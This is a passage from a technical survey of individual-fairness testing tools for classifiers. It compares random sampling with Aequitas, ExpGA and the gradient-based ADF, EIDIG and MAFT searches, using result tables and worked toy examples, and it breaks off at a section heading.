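Comparisons with directed tools usually count how many discriminatory instances each one finds in an hour. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, also provide the true share of discriminatory inputs, which most such comparisons lack. Their models were ensembles of 50 small decision trees, not neural networks. Such an ensemble divides the input domain into boxes and gives the same decision throughout each box, so an SMT solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints) can locate every discriminatory region.

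The table lists five of their exact scores alongside the number of instances that four tools found in an hour. SG uses symbolic reasoning, ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm, and AFT uses a surrogate model (a simpler model that imitates the one being tested).

| Dataset and attribute | Exact causal score | Themis | SG | ExpGA | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.17% | 2,257 | 1,744 | 6,942 | 155,892 |
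| COMPAS, sex | 1.46% | 1,678 | 113 | 319 | 3,793 |
| Adult, age | 0.36% | 91 | 309 | 6,801 | 94,328 |
| LSAC (law students), age | 0.09% | 75 | 0 | 18,481 | 0 |
| German Credit, age | 0.04% | 12 | 29 | 1,930 | 66 |

(For LSAC, the paper's description of the data lists race and sex as the protected attributes, so "age" may be a slip for race.)

Themis found far fewer discriminatory instances than the best directed tool in every row, and the gap was widest where discrimination was rare. However, it found more than ExpGA on COMPAS, and it found 75 on LSAC, where SG and AFT found none. A directed search can look in the wrong places for an hour, whereas random sampling finds instances at a rate that depends on how common they are.

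Themis also seems to find fewer instances partly because its software is slow. If it sampled uniformly and 0.04% of inputs are discriminatory, finding 12 in an hour means it checked about 30,000 inputs, or eight a second. A program making a million predictions a second could check at least 10,000 inputs a second, even if it had to try 100 ages for each. It would find about four discriminatory instances a second and pass ExpGA's hourly total in under ten minutes. Hourly counts therefore partly reflect how efficiently each tool is implemented, though random sampling would still struggle to find much rarer cases.

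The number of discriminatory instances a directed tool finds does not indicate how common they are. ExpGA found 58 times as many on LSAC as on COMPAS, although their share of inputs was 16 times higher on COMPAS. With random sampling, dividing the number of instances found by the number of inputs drawn estimates this share directly, and the estimate is unbiased if the number of draws is fixed beforehand.

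Researchers still use random sampling as a baseline. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran Themis, a random-sampling tool, for an hour on each of 20 neural networks. On one network trained on Adult, they counted 7,173 discriminatory instances from Themis, 26,647 from ExpGA and 38,049 from LIMI, the tool introduced in *Latent Imitator*. *FairTest* (2026) tests groups of programs that learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In one set-up, random testing found an average of 84.3 fairness failures, compared with 1,126.5 for the paper's directed search with the same number of trial runs.

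Akash and colleagues also use sampling to estimate how often a program discriminates. Their example is an invented hiring program that considers only college rank and years of experience. In their model of the applicant population, ethnicity affects college rank. They drew 30,000 applicants from that population, changed each one's ethnicity and adjusted the college rank to match. The decision changed for 2,250 of them, or 7.5%, and the error formula gives a margin of about 0.4 points at 99% confidence. Changing ethnicity alone would not have changed any decisions, because ethnicity is not an input to the program.

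Readers can inspect and dispute the population model behind that 7.5%. The distribution of inputs from a directed search is much harder to state because it depends on where the search succeeded.

Auditors of language models face the same choice when each query costs money. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) compares several ways of choosing queries from a fixed pool, including uniform sampling and stratified sampling, which draws from each group in proportion to its size. Another option is to query the cases where the model is least certain. According to the paper, this can speed up some estimates, but it can also concentrate queries in narrow regions and bias the selection.

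Random sampling is the better method for measuring how often a model discriminates, but it is a poor way to collect rare examples because each draw is independent of what earlier draws found. A network that discriminates against one applicant may well discriminate against others with almost identical records. Aequitas, the first tool to exploit this pattern, starts with random draws and then searches around each discriminatory instance it finds.

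## How does probabilistic search use one discriminatory case to find more?

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) divides Aequitas's search into a global phase and a local phase. The global phase samples inputs uniformly from the whole input domain, as Themis does, and keeps the discriminatory instances as seeds. The local phase takes many small steps away from each seed and checks after every step whether the new input is also discriminatory. According to Chen and colleagues, most later search tools keep this two-phase scheme but differ in how they carry out each phase.

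*Aequitas* (2018) introduced an unrelated bias-auditing toolkit with the same name, which does not search for inputs. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2022) describes it as a Python library that computes fairness metrics on data the user uploads.

### Why discriminatory instances should cluster

The local phase assumes that discriminatory instances lie close together. Udeshi and colleagues derive this from robustness, the property that a small change to a model's input rarely changes its output much. Suppose a model approves a man and refuses an otherwise identical woman. If both worked one more hour a week, a robust model would probably still approve him and refuse her, so the new pair would also be discriminatory.

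The argument needs a model that is steady when unprotected features change but not when the protected attribute does. A linear scoring rule shows when both can be true. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the unprotected features, adds $c$ points for members of group 1, and approves anyone who reaches a threshold $t$. An input is then discriminatory exactly when

$$t - c \le w \cdot x < t$$

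These inputs form a strip $c$ points wide. A step that changes feature $i$ by 1 moves the score by $w_i$ points. Most steps that start in the strip stay in it if $w_i$ is much smaller than $c$, but every step leaves it if $w_i$ is at least $c$. In the toy network from the first section, group membership is worth 2 points and an income band is worth 1, so two neighbouring bands, 2 and 3, are discriminatory. If each band were worth 3 points, a step of one band from a discriminatory input would never land on another.

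### How Aequitas chooses its steps

Each local step picks one unprotected feature and adds or subtracts 1. The next step starts from the changed input, even if that input was not discriminatory, so the search can wander out of a cluster. Udeshi and colleagues built three versions:

- Aequitas random gives every feature the same chance and adds or subtracts with equal probability.
- Aequitas semi-directed still picks features at random but learns which direction works for each one.
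- Aequitas fully-directed also learns which features to change.

To learn directions, the tool stores a probability $q_i$ of subtracting 1 from feature $i$. It starts at 0.5 and moves by a fixed offset $\Delta$ after each step that changes the feature:

$$q_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(q_i + \Delta,\ 1) & \text{if subtracting succeeded or adding failed} \\ \max(q_i - \Delta,\ 0) & \text{if adding succeeded or subtracting failed} \end{cases}$$

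A step succeeds if it produces a discriminatory instance. The fully directed version also stores a probability $p_i$ of picking feature $i$. After a success with that feature, it adds an offset to $p_i$ and divides all the probabilities by their new total so that they again sum to 1. A failure leaves them unchanged.

With four features, each $p_i$ starts at 0.25. If changing one feature succeeds and the offset is 0.05, its probability rises to 0.30 and the total to 1.05. Dividing by this total gives that feature a probability of 0.286 and the others 0.238 each. Nine successes in a row would make the search pick the feature more than half the time. Udeshi and colleagues used an offset of 0.001, which would require 406 successes in a row for the same shift. They warn that too large an offset can keep the search from ever exploring some discriminatory regions, while too small an offset makes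 the directed versions behave like the random one.

The rule for picking features tends to narrow the search. If the search happens to try one feature more often than an equally good one, that feature's probability of being picked increases more often, and after enough successes the search settles on one feature even if all are equally good. In the linear model above, changes to features with small weights succeed most often because they keep the score inside the strip. The fully directed version therefore tends to produce many variants of one person that differ in details the model barely uses.

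The toy network has only one unprotected feature, so the search only has to learn in which direction to change it. The table shows one possible local search starting from income band 3, again with an offset of 0.05.

| Step | Change | New band | Discriminatory? | Probability of subtracting next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | yes | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | yes | 0.55 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | no | 0.50 |
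| 3 | +1 | 2 | yes | 0.45 |
| 4 | +1 | 3 | yes | 0.40 |
| 5 | +1 | 4 | no | 0.45 |
| 6 | −1 | 3 | yes | 0.50 |

Four of the six steps succeeded, but only step 1 reached a discriminatory band that the search had not already visited. The probability ended at its starting value because the right direction is up from band 1 but down from band 4, and a single probability per feature cannot represent both. Aequitas also initializes these probabilities only once, at the start of the local phase, and carries them over from seed to seed. A direction that worked for one applicant therefore influences the search around a very different one.

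### Success rates on six classifiers

Udeshi and colleagues tested Aequitas on six classifiers that predict income from US census data, with gender as the protected attribute. The classifiers were a neural network, a support vector machine (SVM), an SVM designed to be fair, a decision tree, a random forest (which combines many trees), and an ensemble of the decision tree and random forest. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the training examples. The table gives the percentage of generated inputs that were discriminatory and the time in seconds to generate 10,000 discriminatory inputs.

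| Classifier | Uniform random search | Aequitas random | Semi-directed | Fully directed | Time, uniform random | Time, fully directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.45% | 39.4% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 1,590 | 228 |
| SVM | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.57% | 1.22% | 7,160 | 2,190 |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.15% | 2.39% | 2.90% | 6,157 | 208 |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 18.3% | 21.7% | 35.0% | 9,563 | 1,145 |
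| Decision tree | 0.49% | 2.33% | 2.89% | 6.65% | 1,035 | 254 |
| Ensemble | 8.23% | 22.3% | 36.1% | 37.9% | 6,369 | 989 |

The fully directed version had the highest success rate on every classifier, on average 9.6 times that of uniform random search. Much of the gain came from starting at known discriminatory instances, since even Aequitas random, which learns nothing, raised the rate on the fair SVM from 3.45% to 39.4%.

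The often-quoted figure of 70% comes from that one classifier. On the neural network, 97% of the inputs that the fully directed version generated were not discriminatory, even though every local search started from a discriminatory input. Either the clusters of discriminatory inputs in that network are thin or the walks left them quickly, and it is impossible to tell which from the published rates.

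Many of the discriminatory inputs the tool found were probably repeats. Udeshi and colleagues put the input domain at $10^6$ inputs and estimate that 3.86% of them, or about 38,600, are discriminatory for the fair SVM. Yet the fully directed version generated 357,375 inputs and counted 70.3% of them, or about 251,000, as discriminatory. Without many repeats, the domain would have to be much larger than stated.

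### Why the success rate does not measure discrimination

In the toy trace, 67% of the steps produced a discriminatory instance, but the network's causal discrimination score is 1/3. The local phase picks inputs near discriminatory instances it has already found, so its success rate depends on how tightly such instances cluster and how well the search stays among them.

The success rate cannot even show which model has more discriminatory inputs. Fully directed search had a success rate of 70.3% on the fair SVM and 35.0% on the random forest, although discriminatory inputs were more than twice as common in the random forest.

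Aequitas estimates how common discriminatory inputs are without using its search results. It draws a batch of inputs uniformly, calculates the percentage that are discriminatory, repeats this many times and averages the percentages. With batches of 1,000, the average settled after about 400 repetitions. This is equivalent to one uniform sample of about 400,000 inputs, so it estimates the causal discrimination score just as Themis does. The estimates were 8.84% for the random forest, 3.86% for the fair SVM and 0.39% for the neural network, all close to the success rates of uniform random search. Udeshi and colleagues specify fresh uniform samples, although Chen and colleagues describe Aequitas as estimating the proportion from the cases it generates. If that meant the cases found by local search, the estimate would be badly biased. Udeshi and colleagues also use these estimates to check whether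 retraining on the discriminatory inputs found by the search makes a model fairer.

By this measure, the ordinary SVM discriminated on an estimated 0.33% of inputs, and the fair SVM on nearly 12 times as many. Galhotra and colleagues' fairness-aware decision tree had a similar problem.

### Other ways to choose the steps

KOSEI, a tool by Sano and colleagues (2022), replaces the probabilities in the local phase with a fixed routine. Chen and colleagues explain that Aequitas draws one feature at a time at random, whereas KOSEI changes every unprotected feature in turn and lets the user limit the number of iterations. On the toy network, a systematic search that tried both directions and continued from each new find would map the whole cluster in three checks: bands 2 and 4 from band 3, then band 1 from band 2. The trace above took six steps and established no more than that. A fixed routine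 also can't come to concentrate on one feature. However, it checks features that take the search out of the cluster as often as features that keep it there.

The global phase has a different weakness, because its seeds depend on chance. Perez Morales, Kitamura and Takada (*Coverage-Guided Fairness Testing*, 2021) point out that random testing gives different results on each run. Their tool uses combinatorial testing instead, according to *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (Mamman, Imam and colleagues, 2023). This technique builds a small set of inputs in which, for example, every pair of values of any two features occurs at least once.

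Xie and Wu (2020) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. According to Mamman and colleagues, the tested model is part of the program's environment, each action alters an input, and the rewards guide the program towards discriminatory inputs. Because the program observes the current state before it acts, it could in principle learn to raise a feature in one part of the domain and lower it in another. Aequitas cannot learn this because it uses a single probability per feature.

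### Breeding discriminatory inputs

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExpGA, a tool that changes both phases. ExpGA needs the model's decisions and the probability it assigns to each label, but no access to the model's internals.

ExpGA chooses seeds by running an explanation method called LIME on real records. LIME fits a simple linear model to the tested model's behaviour around one record and ranks the features by how much they influenced that prediction. ExpGA keeps the records in which the protected attribute ranks high, on the reasoning that changing it is most likely to reverse the decision in those records. The seeds need not be discriminatory themselves. Fan and colleagues set the cut-off so that about a fifth of records qualified. For German Credit, the cut-off was rank 14 of 20 features, so in most records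 the protected attribute was among the least influential.

A genetic algorithm then treats the seeds as a population and repeats four steps:

1. It scores each record's fitness, which is how much the predicted probability of a label changes when only the protected attribute changes.
2. It draws a new population of the same size, giving each record a chance proportional to its fitness. A record with a gap of 0.4 is four times as likely to be drawn as one with a gap of 0.1.
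3. It pairs up records and swaps a random run of features between them, with a crossover rate of 0.9. It then replaces each unprotected feature with another valid value with a probability of 0.05.
4. It checks every resulting record and saves those that are discriminatory.

Aequitas records only whether a step succeeded. Fitness gives the search more information, because it ranks a record with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.55 as more sensitive to the protected attribute than one with 0.90 and 0.89, even though the model approves both copies of each. But a large gap does not guarantee a discriminatory instance. If a tester used the toy network's $h$ as the score, bands 3, 4 and 5 would all have the maximum gap of 2, but of these only band 3 is discriminatory. Band 2 is also discriminatory, although its gap is only 1.

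Fan and colleagues ran ExpGA, Aequitas and the gradient-based tool ADF for an hour each on a five-layer neural network with 128 neurons per layer. The table shows the average number of discriminatory instances each tool found over 30 runs, with success rates in brackets.

| Dataset and attribute | Aequitas | ADF | ExpGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 1,797 (2.1%) | 24,974 (21.5%) | 141,049 (28.7%) |
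| Adult, age | 1,107 (9.0%) | 21,795 (54.3%) | 29,467 (67.8%) |
| Adult, race | 551 (2.5%) | 8,097 (17.1%) | 30,171 (33.4%) |
| German Credit, sex | 1,596 (4.2%) | 8,052 (12.9%) | 65,009 (23.1%) |
| German Credit, age | 5,146 (43.8%) | 5,957 (27.5%) | 34,048 (73.4%) |
| Bank Marketing, age | 2,915 (19.7%) | 11,852 (43.4%) | 27,099 (57.9%) |

Over the six tests, ExpGA found about 25 times as many instances as Aequitas and four times as many as ADF. With a random forest and an SVM included, it averaged a 49% success rate and about 0.2 seconds per instance found. When Fan and colleagues kept the seeds but replaced the genetic algorithm with random exploration, no success rate exceeded 6%. Most of ExpGA's advantage therefore comes from selecting and recombining records rather than from the seeds.

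They also made a two-dimensional plot of 1,000 discriminatory cases from each tool, and ExpGA's cases covered the largest area. This suggests that recombination spreads the search more widely than single steps do, although the plot loses most of the differences between records with 13 or more features.

ExpGA does not always perform this well. On Zhao and colleagues' COMPAS model, Themis found more. Du and Chen criticise existing generators for treating all unprotected features as equally important, as ExpGA does when it mutates them. Their framework stops the generator from altering the unprotected feature that the protected attribute influences most. The framework improved results in 1,209 of 1,296 cases across six generators, including ExpGA.

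### Where clustering fails, and what happens on deep networks

Category codes are a problem for a search that adds or subtracts 1. If a dataset codes teachers as 3 and lawyers as 4, moving from 3 to 4 is the smallest numerical change possible, but it may change the prediction a great deal. Robustness is therefore no reason to expect the two inputs to get the same decision. It also doesn't help the search find clusters that the global phase missed, because small steps rarely cross the gap between distant clusters.

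Udeshi and colleagues acknowledge that Aequitas depends on the model being robust, which they consider a reasonable expectation for models in real use. Neural networks may not be robust, because slight, deliberately chosen changes to an input can reverse their decisions. Udeshi and colleagues reply that such inputs make up only a small part of the domain, and that the search becomes less likely to explore regions where it finds no discrimination.

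Zhang and colleagues state that the earlier testing methods work well only on traditional models and perform poorly on deep learning models. Fan and colleagues' results for Aequitas support this only in part. Aequitas did worse than its rivals on the neural network, but its own success rate was even lower on the SVM. For sex in Adult, the rate was 2.1% on both the neural network and the random forest, and 0.35% on the SVM. For age in Bank Marketing, it was 19.7% on the network and 0.13% on the SVM.

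In *MAFT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared Aequitas with their own tool, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs, on six-layer networks and 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Their tool found almost 15 times as many discriminatory instances, but 28% fewer per second. Aequitas was therefore quick at first but then stopped finding new instances. The researchers attribute this to the way Aequitas reinforces past successes, which traps it in duplicate search paths. Its update rule for picking features would have this effect.

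Better seeds remove much of the problem. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022) tested a method that trains a second model on data with altered protected attributes and looks for records where its predictions differ from the original model's. The method then groups those records by the reasons for the difference and takes seeds from each group in turn. On average, 41.5% of these seeds were discriminatory from the start, compared with 4.1% of random seeds.

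With its usual seeds, Aequitas found an average of 123 discriminatory instances across seven combinations of dataset and attribute, while ADF found 3,621. With the new seeds, Aequitas found 3,225. Its local phase had not changed, so most of the original shortfall came from the global phase. In that phase, Aequitas draws uniformly and can't use a failed draw to choose the next one, whereas ADF uses the network's gradients to move a failed draw towards the decision boundary.

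## How do gradients guide the search?

*White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), which uses gradients in both phases of its search. Zhang and colleagues published an extended version in 2021. *Contexts Matter* (2024) found that Aequitas, ADF and ADF's successor EIDIG were the three most used generators across 53 studies.

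### What a gradient measures

A network's gradient at an input gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. In a small example network from Zhang and colleagues, one feature reaches the output by two routes, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 along one and 1.0 and 0.2 along the other. Raising that feature by 1 therefore raises the output by 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45. A real network has far too many routes to list, but backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the rates for all features in one pass forward through the layers and one pass back.

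Researchers first used gradients in this way for adversarial attacks, which look for slight changes to an input that reverse a model's decision. The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial J(x, y)}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the label $y$ a low probability. Every feature moves by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, so label $y$ becomes less likely. Because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient, a rough estimate can be good enough.

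ADF searches for two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, but fall on opposite sides of the model's decision boundary. An attack on a single input doesn't test for this. If a man and an otherwise identical woman get almost the same output, moving them towards the boundary will probably carry both across it, and they will still get the same decision.

### The global phase

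ADF starts from real records. It sorts them into four clusters of similar records and takes seeds from each cluster in turn, so that the seeds come from different parts of the data. For each seed $x$ it repeats these steps up to ten times:

1. It checks whether $x$ is discriminatory. If so, it saves $x$ and goes on to the next seed.
2. Otherwise it picks $x'$, the copy with other protected values whose output differs most from that of $x$.
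3. It computes the gradient of the loss at $x$ and at $x'$.
4. It moves each unprotected feature by one unit if the two gradients have the same sign for that feature, and leaves the feature alone if they don't.
5. It clips the result, which means replacing any value outside its permitted range with the nearest permitted one.

The toy network from the first section computes $h = \max(0,\ x + 2a - 3)$ and approves when $h$ is at least 1. Its slope with respect to income is 1 wherever $h$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. The network approves an applicant in income band 5 in either group. Lowering the income makes approval less likely for both twins, so the search moves toward lower incomes.

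| Band $x$ | $h$ when $a = 0$ | $h$ when $a = 1$ | Slopes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 (approve) | 4 (approve) | 1 and 1 | move down |
| 4 | 1 (approve) | 3 (approve) | 1 and 1 | move down |
| 3 | 0 (refuse) | 2 (approve) | | discriminatory pair |
| 0 | 0 (refuse) | 0 (refuse) | 0 and 0 | no direction |

The search needs two moves from band 5. It cannot move from band 0 because both slopes are zero there, so the applicant stays in band 0 through all ten rounds. It fails in the same way from band 1, although the neighbouring band 2 is discriminatory.

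The census record from the first section was not discriminatory, but one round was enough to make it so. That round changed five of the 13 fields, including weekly hours, which rose from 40 to 41. The largest change came mostly from clipping. The country field held 100, the code for a missing value, and the gradient step lowered it by only 1. Clipping then set the field to 39, the highest code for an actual country, so the missing value was replaced with a country.

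Zhang and colleagues' reason for the sign rule in step 4 is weak. They suggest that moving features whose gradients share a sign can widen the gap between the twins' outputs, because the difference between the two gradients is zero there. But two gradients with the same sign need not be equal, and if they were, the move would shift both outputs equally and leave the gap unchanged. A simpler explanation, suggested by the toy network, is that both twins approach the boundary and one reaches it first. Features whose gradients have opposite signs, which the sign rule excludes, look more promising, because changing one would push one twin towards the boundary and the other away from it. The experiments on tabular data compare ADF with other tools, not with a version of ADF that uses another rule, so they cannot show which rule is better.

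Another problem is that the paper defines the loss by the record's true label. If the network already misclassifies a record, raising that loss would push the record further from the boundary. Wang and colleagues avoid this by defining the sign method with the network's predicted label.

### The local phase

Once ADF has a discriminatory pair, it needs the opposite kind of step. The twins are on different sides of the boundary, and a good step leaves them there. Changing feature $i$ by one unit changes the output by roughly the size of its gradient, so ADF prefers features with small gradients. It adds up the sizes for the two twins and picks each unprotected feature with a probability inversely proportional to the total:

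$$s_i = |g_i| + |g'_i|, \qquad p_i = \frac{1/s_i}{\sum_j 1/s_j}$$

It then adds or subtracts 1 at random and checks the new input.

The linear scoring rule from the previous section shows why this works. The discriminatory inputs formed a strip, and steps that changed a feature with a small weight stayed inside it. The gradients of a linear rule are its weights, so if there were three features with weights 1, 2 and 4, ADF would pick them with probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. Unlike Aequitas, ADF recomputes the probabilities for each input, which matters in a deep network because the gradients differ between inputs.

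When searching around the census record with 41 working hours, ADF gave weekly hours a 0.612 probability of being selected, country 0.131 and every other feature 0.075 or less. The combined gradient for hours was therefore about a fifth of that for country. ADF picked hours, subtracted 1, and found that the record with 40 hours was also discriminatory.

That probability partly reflects the unit of measurement. One hour is a tiny part of the range of working hours, but a step of 1 covers the whole range of a yes-or-no field. *fAux* (2022), which checks fairness by comparing a model's gradients with those of an auxiliary model, warns that differences in range can bias gradients towards some features. If the gradients near this record stay similar, about six in ten local steps will change only the person's working hours.

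### ADF against Aequitas and a symbolic tool

Zhang and colleagues tested ADF on six-layer networks trained on Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing. Each tool tried 1,000 inputs in the global phase (600 for German Credit), then took 1,000 local steps around each discriminatory instance it had found. The table shows how many discriminatory instances each tool found in the global phase, how many distinct ones it had found after both phases (with success rates in brackets), and how long it took to find 1,000 of them.

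| Dataset and attribute | Starting points, Aequitas | Starting points, ADF | Total found, Aequitas | Total found, ADF | Seconds per 1,000, Aequitas | Seconds per 1,000, ADF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 101 | 658 | 6,045 (11%) | 256,980 (52%) | 173 | 59 |
| Adult, race | 95 | 456 | 4,737 (9%) | 139,179 (40%) | 129 | 66 |
| Adult, sex | 37 | 334 | 2,930 (9%) | 47,644 (18%) | 158 | 79 |
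| Bank Marketing, age | 43 | 872 | 8,949 (27%) | 364,758 (52%) | 191 | 107 |
| German Credit, age | 175 | 594 | 38,479 (39%) | 233,664 (59%) | 176 | 65 |
| German Credit, sex | 47 | 451 | 4,996 (15%) | 73,497 (23%) | 156 | 103 |

ADF found about 25 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas on average. The ratio ranges from 6 to 43 across the six tests and is 17 when the tests are combined.

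Much of that advantage comes from ADF running more local search steps. The experiment allowed each tool 1,000 local steps per starting point, so on age in Adult, ADF took 658,000 and Aequitas 101,000. Per starting point, ADF found between 1.5 and 6.5 times as many instances as Aequitas. When the researchers gave both tools the same starting points, ADF's local phase found 2.5 times as many on average. ADF's advantage also grew with the number of seeds, since it kept finding new instances at a steady rate while Aequitas found fewer and fewer.

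The speed comparison is more balanced because it measures the time each tool takes to find a fixed number of discriminatory inputs. ADF took about half as long as Aequitas, and its success rate was about twice as high, so the two tools generated inputs at similar speeds and computing gradients added very little time.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ADF with SG, a symbolic tool that approximates the network with a decision tree and solves constraints to find inputs that would take a different branch. They had to write their own version of SG because the original code was not public. From the same seeds, ADF's global phase found 324% more discriminatory instances than SG's, and its local phase found 32% more. With 500 seconds each, ADF found 6.5 times as many because it tried more inputs; the success rates were almost equal, at 42.8% for ADF and 41.5% for SG. SG needed between 322 and 2,128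 seconds to find 1,000 instances because building the tree and solving the constraints are both slow.

### Cheaper gradients

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) introduced EIDIG, which keeps ADF's two phases but changes how it obtains and uses the gradients. Wang and colleagues describe EIDIG's mechanics in detail because their own tool copies them.

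EIDIG takes the gradient of the output probability instead of the loss, which saves the backward pass through the loss function. This should hardly affect where the global phase goes. With the usual loss, $J = -\log p$, the two gradients are related by

$$\nabla J = -\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$$

Since $p$ is positive, raising the loss and lowering the probability require the same signs. The choice between loss and probability has more effect in the local phase, where the factor $1/p$ differs between the twins and changes how much each contributes to the total.

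In the global phase, EIDIG also adds momentum, which can carry a search past small local dips. It keeps a running total $m$ for each twin and updates it in every round by $m \leftarrow 0.5\,m + g$, where $g$ is the current gradient. Suppose a feature's gradient is +4 in the first round and −1 in the second. ADF would reverse direction, but EIDIG's total is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = +1, so it keeps moving in the same direction.

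EIDIG reduces computation most in the local phase. Each step barely changes the input, so EIDIG recomputes the gradients only every five steps, on the assumption that they barely change either. For 1,000 steps around one seed, this reduces the number of gradient computations from 2,000 to about 400. The search also returns to the last discriminatory input after a failed step.

The EIDIG paper reports 19.11% more discriminatory instances than the best earlier method and a speedup of 121.49%. Later comparisons support the speedup but not the 19.11% increase. Going by Wang and colleagues' percentages, EIDIG found about 2% more instances than ADF at about twice the speed. In *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025), it found 3% more in less than a third of the time. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, it found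 14% fewer.

Several of EIDIG's settings are justified only by having worked in trials. These include the interval of five steps, the four clusters that both tools use, and the momentum factor of 0.5, which Wang and colleagues report gave EIDIG its best performance. The limit of ten global rounds also comes from experience, since most successful searches need fewer than five. A step size of 1 is the smallest possible change to a coded category, but Zhang and colleagues say that finding a good value for other kinds of data may need more research. Steps that are too large can skip discriminatory inputs in the local phase, and steps that are too small rarely reach any in the global phase.

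ADF's random choice between adding and subtracting is also untested. If the twins' gradients have opposite signs for a feature, one direction moves both twins away from the boundary, and ADF could identify that direction from the gradients it has already computed.

### When the gradient is zero

The seed in band 0 of the toy network is stuck because the network's only neuron outputs 0 for both twins and still outputs 0 after a small change in income. In a large network, a small change usually alters the output of at least some neurons. But the networks in these experiments narrow towards the end. Several studies use one with layers of 30, 20, 15, 10, 5 and 1 neurons. If its hidden neurons work like the toy network's, the gradient is exactly zero for any input that makes all five neurons in the last hidden layer output 0, whatever the earlier layers output.

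Very confident predictions cause a similar problem. A two-label classifier usually converts a score $z$ into a probability $p$ with a function whose slope is $p(1-p)$. The slope is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. The global phase can still use small gradients because they have signs. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ passes about 17, so the computed slope is 0.

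Momentum doesn't help a search that starts where the gradient is zero, because adding half of the previous momentum to the current gradient still gives zero. In the local phase, ADF's formula divides by the total gradient, so it is undefined when that total is 0.

NeuronFair directs the search at particular neurons. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a response to vanishing gradients in ADF. *NeuronFair* (2021) reports that the tool takes about half as long as ADF and 79% as long as EIDIG, but Quan and colleagues found that it took nearly three times as long as EIDIG.

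*fAux* suggests integrated gradients as another remedy for its own test. They average the gradient along a path between two inputs. On the toy network, the average slope from band 0 to band 5 is 0.4 for group 0 and 0.8 for group 1. Both are positive, so a search that used these averages would move up from band 0 and reach the discriminatory band 2 in two moves. This requires several gradient computations instead of one.

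Gradients may also be least useful on models with few discriminatory inputs, where testers most need help. Quan and colleagues produced such models by retraining networks on copies of their data with the protected attributes flipped. On these networks ADF found an average of 979 discriminatory instances and EIDIG 840, while LIMI, which uses no gradients from the tested model, found 1,425. The researchers suggest that fairer models have smoother gradients, which guide the search less well, but they did not measure smoothness, and NeuronFair, which uses gradients, found 2,011 instances on the same networks.

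### Estimating gradients from outputs

Wang and colleagues' tool MAFT follows EIDIG's procedure without needing the network's weights, because it estimates each gradient from the model's outputs:

$$\tilde{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

MAFT estimates the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ by raising that feature by $h$, leaving the others unchanged, and dividing the change in the output by $h$. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 2$, where the true slope is 4, a step of 0.001 gives 4.001. The error shrinks in proportion to $h$.

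Wang and colleagues tested step sizes $h$ from $10^{-10}$ to 10 and recommend 1, the smallest difference between two coded values. At $10^{-6}$ and below, MAFT did worse than ADF because the output changed too little for a usable estimate. Results were stable from just above $10^{-5}$ up to 10, apart from a lower success rate at 10. With $h = 1$, the estimate measures the effect of one actual search step, which is arguably more relevant than the slope at a point.

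A coarse step can give a nonzero gradient estimate even where the model's output is locally flat. In the toy network's band 0, a step of 1 gives an estimate of 0 for both groups, but a step of 4 gives 0.25 for group 0 and 0.75 for group 1, which is enough to send the search upwards.

For a record with $n$ features, each estimate needs $n + 1$ predictions. That is 14 for the 13-feature census record and 28 for a pair. MAFT puts the altered copies into a single batch, so it runs the model only twice per estimate, once on the batch and once on the original. This takes about as long as a forward and a backward pass. Batching saves time but doesn't reduce the number of predictions, so an auditor who pays for each prediction would pay for all 28. For the medical-expenditure dataset in the same experiments, which has 137 features, a pair needs 276 predictions.

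Wang and colleagues' comparison of MAFT with Aequitas (see the previous section) also included ADF and EIDIG. With up to 1,000 seeds and 1,000 local steps per find, MAFT found 7.92% more discriminatory instances than ADF and ran 70.77% faster. It found 5.58% more than EIDIG but ran 15.91% slower. Neither difference in the number of instances found was statistically significant, nor was the difference in speed from EIDIG. On most of the datasets, MAFT's estimated gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions.

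White-box access therefore helps the tester very little on networks of this size. But MAFT still needs the model's probabilities, and many deployed systems return only a decision. Wang and colleagues suggest assigning the chosen label a probability of 1, an approach they call coarse. The estimated gradient is then 0 unless a single step reverses the decision, so it would give the search no direction across nearly the whole domain.

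### Better seeds, and searches without gradients

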